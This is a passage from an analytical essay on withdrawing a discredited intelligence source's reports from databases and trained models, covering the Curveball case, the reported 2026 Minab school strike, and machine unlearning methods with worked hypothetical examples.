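Another source had seemed to corroborate Curveball. He was associated with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown, and he supplied a single report about mobile laboratories. In May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it neither withdrew the report nor attached the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his, which was not always obvious from the text. By July they were using the report again, and it appeared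 in a major intelligence estimate that October and in Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech. He raised no objection because, he said, he did not know that the claim came from that source.

The commission judged that sources linked to the exile group had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments, so withdrawing this one report would probably not have changed them. Withdrawing Curveball's reports would have left very little of the case for biological weapons. The CIA official who had called the December meeting told the commission that, without Curveball, it rested on one other human source, "but not much more".

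Defense HUMINT later began reissuing fabricators' reports with a warning attached. But in 2005 the agencies still had no electronic system for tracking which sources a finished assessment had used, so they could not reliably find everything a withdrawn report had influenced.

### The correction that missed the target database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. Nobody has suggested that an informant lied, but the case is relevant here because an analyst had reportedly noticed the mistake years earlier.

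The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. An American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times story relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

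A preliminary military inquiry found that officers at US Central Command had set the coordinates for a strike on a school in Iran using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, 2026). CNN's sources said that military databases contained warnings that information about possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

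Most of this comes from unnamed officials. Members of Congress said the officer in charge of the full investigation submitted a first version in April. A US official told Cohen that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

The role of AI is also unsettled. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed human error, and former military leaders told Semafor that the compound would have been on a list compiled over decades. Later press accounts, also citing officials, listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Either way, a model that drew only on the official database would have received the old classification, because the correction was recorded elsewhere.

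An army could make a similar mistake by noting in an informant's personnel file that he is a liar while leaving the people he accused on its target list. To prevent this, the system would have to connect the two records and block any action that relied on the withdrawn report until someone had reviewed it. If the system only displayed a warning, officers could click past it, as the commanders in Minab's case reportedly did.

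### Taking a source out of a model

Deleting a report from a database does not change a model that has already learned from it. The surest remedy is to train a new model without the source's reports. For a simple risk model covering 100,000 people, this might take minutes, so the main difficulty is usually finding everything that came from the source.

Suppose the army exposes the informant who falsely accused 20 members of a 500-strong rival clan. He gave 15 of the names to the army and the other five to an allied unit, which passed them to the army as its own reports. If the army deletes the 15 and retrains its model, the share of the clan on its list falls from 4 to 1 per cent. That is still more than five times the share among everyone else.

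Retraining a large neural network takes much more computation. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to limit the work in *Machine Unlearning* (2020). Engineers train separate models on separate parts of the data, as in the voting defence against false labels. To remove a record, they retrain only the model trained on the part that contains it. They can also add each part's data in stages and save a copy of the model after each stage, then restart from the last copy made before they added the record.

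This works best if all of a source's reports are in the same part. An agency that had divided its data into 50 parts would then have to retrain only one model after exposing the source. If it had scattered 20 of his reports among the parts at random, it could expect to retrain about 17 models.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead, for example by training it briefly to do worse on the examples it is supposed to forget. This is faster than retraining, but engineers then have to test whether those examples still influence the model. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, and it considers poisoned data an especially informative test. If a method is as good as retraining without the poison, the behaviour the poison caused should disappear. Pawelczyk and others ran such tests on several kinds of attack and model,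 and existing methods often failed.

A test of the army's model would have to include people the informant never mentioned, because the model might stop giving high scores to the 20 people he accused but still give high scores to the other 480 members of the clan.

Approximate methods also depend on finding most of the bad data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that they deteriorate rapidly when engineers have identified less than 80 per cent of it. The army found 15 of the informant's 20 names, or 75 per cent. The paper's results come from research datasets, so 80 per cent is not a safe cut-off for a military list, where even one missed name can matter to a small family.

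### Finding the people whose scores depended on him

An agency can find out whom it flagged because of the source by scoring everyone with two models, one trained with his reports and one without. If only the first model flags someone, the flag depended on the source. If only the second does, his reports had kept that person from being flagged, either because the source vouched for them or because the people he accused took the top places in the ranking.

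When retraining would take too much compute, engineers can use influence estimates. Software calculates how the model's parameters would shift if one label counted slightly less, and how far that shift would move each person's score. It uses the slope and curvature of the model's training error around the current parameters, so it doesn't require a second model. The result is an approximation, least reliable when the change is large or the model is complicated.

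Checking one label at a time can also hide a source's influence. The fish dealer's twelve accusations raised the drivers' group to a score of 0.42, just over the threshold of 0.4, so the police flagged everyone in it. Removing any one accusation lowers the score only to 0.41, which is still over the threshold, so no single accusation seems responsible for the flags. Removing all twelve lowers it to 0.25. Adding up the effects of removing each one separately gives an estimated score of 0.29, which still understates the dealer's influence. The agency should remove all of a source's reports at once, including any the source is known to have passed through other people.

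The agency could also check which flags depend on a single source before it suspects any source of lying. If the model is small, the agency could retrain it without each source's reports in turn and list the flags that disappear. An investigator could then check those cases before the agency acts on them.

### The clan after its accuser is exposed

By the time the army exposes the informant, the 20 names it put on a list may have led to other entries. In the earlier example, the army's model flagged the other 480 members of the clan, police searched their homes, and a clerk added 24 men with unlicensed rifles to the list of militants. The table shows what happens as the army removes these entries.

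| Entries the army has removed | Clan members still listed | Share of the clan | Times the share outside the clan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 8.8% | 49 |
| The informant's 20 | 24 | 4.8% | 27 |
| The informant's 20 and the 24 arrests | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Even after the army deletes all the informant's accusations, the clan looks riskier than it did before the searches, when the last column would have read 22. A retrained model would send the police back to the same homes.

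Searching the list for the informant's reports would miss the 24 arrests, because the police supplied those entries. The men did have rifles, but the police found rifles at the regional rate of one in 20, so the searches provided no evidence that the clan was unusual. The men may still face charges for the rifles, but the army has no reason to keep labeling them "militant" unless it has other evidence against them.

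The error can also spread through later searches. Suppose the army, before learning the truth, had also searched 300 people outside the clan because they often phoned the 24 arrested men. At the regional rate, the searches would have turned up 15 more rifles, and the clerk would have listed 15 more militants. None of those 15 entries would mention the informant or the clan. To find them, the army would have to trace his accusations to the first model, the model's flags to the 24 arrests, and those arrests to the later searches.

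Interrogations can create similar entries. A frightened prisoner may name a neighbour to save himself, and the neighbour's record will then list the prisoner as the source instead of the informant. The army cannot assume that the prisoner lied, but it should review the accusation, because it would not have questioned him without the informant's report.

Withdrawing a report also doesn't show that the accused is innocent. A liar may accuse a real militant, and another source may have named the same man independently. The army should remove the informant's evidence and recalculate from what remains. If nothing remains, the man's status is unknown, and a clerk who entered "not a member" would be making up an answer, much as happened when the Phoenix suspects' files were converted. But if someone is in custody or under surveillance because of the informant, an unknown status is a reason to release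 them or end the surveillance, unless officials have other grounds.

The army also needs to return to the people it overlooked while searching the clan, such as the 2,910 unlisted people who had phoned a known safe house.

### What an agency has to record

None of this is possible unless the agency kept the necessary records from the start. At a minimum it needs:

- a permanent code for each source, attached to every report he makes;
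- a link from each summary, list entry and label to the reports behind it;
- a copy of the data, program and settings used to train each version of a model;
- the model version, score and threshold behind each flag, and what officials did about it;
- the flag or report that prompted each search, arrest or interrogation, carried over to any new label that results;
- a list of the other agencies and allies that received each report.

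Tamper-proof logs can show that nobody has altered these records, but someone must first link each record to its source. Even a crude identifier helps. Because California's gang database identified the force that entered each record, the state's attorney general was able to bar police from using those entered by Los Angeles police, but the ban also covered any accurate entries by other officers in that force.

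A code for each individual is more precise but more dangerous for the informant. Suppose two reports with the same code describe conversations in a town of 10,000 adults, one at a wedding with 200 guests and the other at a meeting of 100 people. If attendance at the two events was unrelated, only about two people would have been at both. Anyone who obtained the reports could soon work out who the informant was.

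The intelligence unit can reduce this risk by giving every report its own random code and keeping the only table that connects the codes to sources. Outside agencies then can't tell which reports came from the same person. When the unit discredits a source, it sends the agencies a list of codes to withdraw. If a model is trained in 50 parts, the unit could also label each report with the number of the part it belongs to. If 500 informants were spread evenly, ten would share each number, so the number alone would not identify any of them.

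This arrangement has two drawbacks. An outside agency could no longer tell when two apparently independent reports came from the same person, so the intelligence unit would have to check for that. The list of withdrawn codes would also reveal that all those reports had a common source, and a source who lied may still need protection. In early 2003 CIA officers warned that exposing Curveball would lead to the deaths of the family he had left in Iraq.

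The unit that holds the table may also be reluctant to use it. According to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling Curveball privately called him a possible fabricator, but said the service would deny this publicly to avoid embarrassment. Someone outside the handling unit, such as an inspector with access to the table, should therefore be able to order a withdrawal.

But if withdrawal is too easy, people can use it to shield the guilty. If one of the 60 smugglers the barman correctly named persuaded the police that the barman was a fraud, he could clear himself and the other 59 at once. The police could instead suspend the barman's reports while they investigated him, keeping the records but taking no action that depended on his word alone. The CIA could have done the same with Curveball's reports during the seven months its managers waited for proof.
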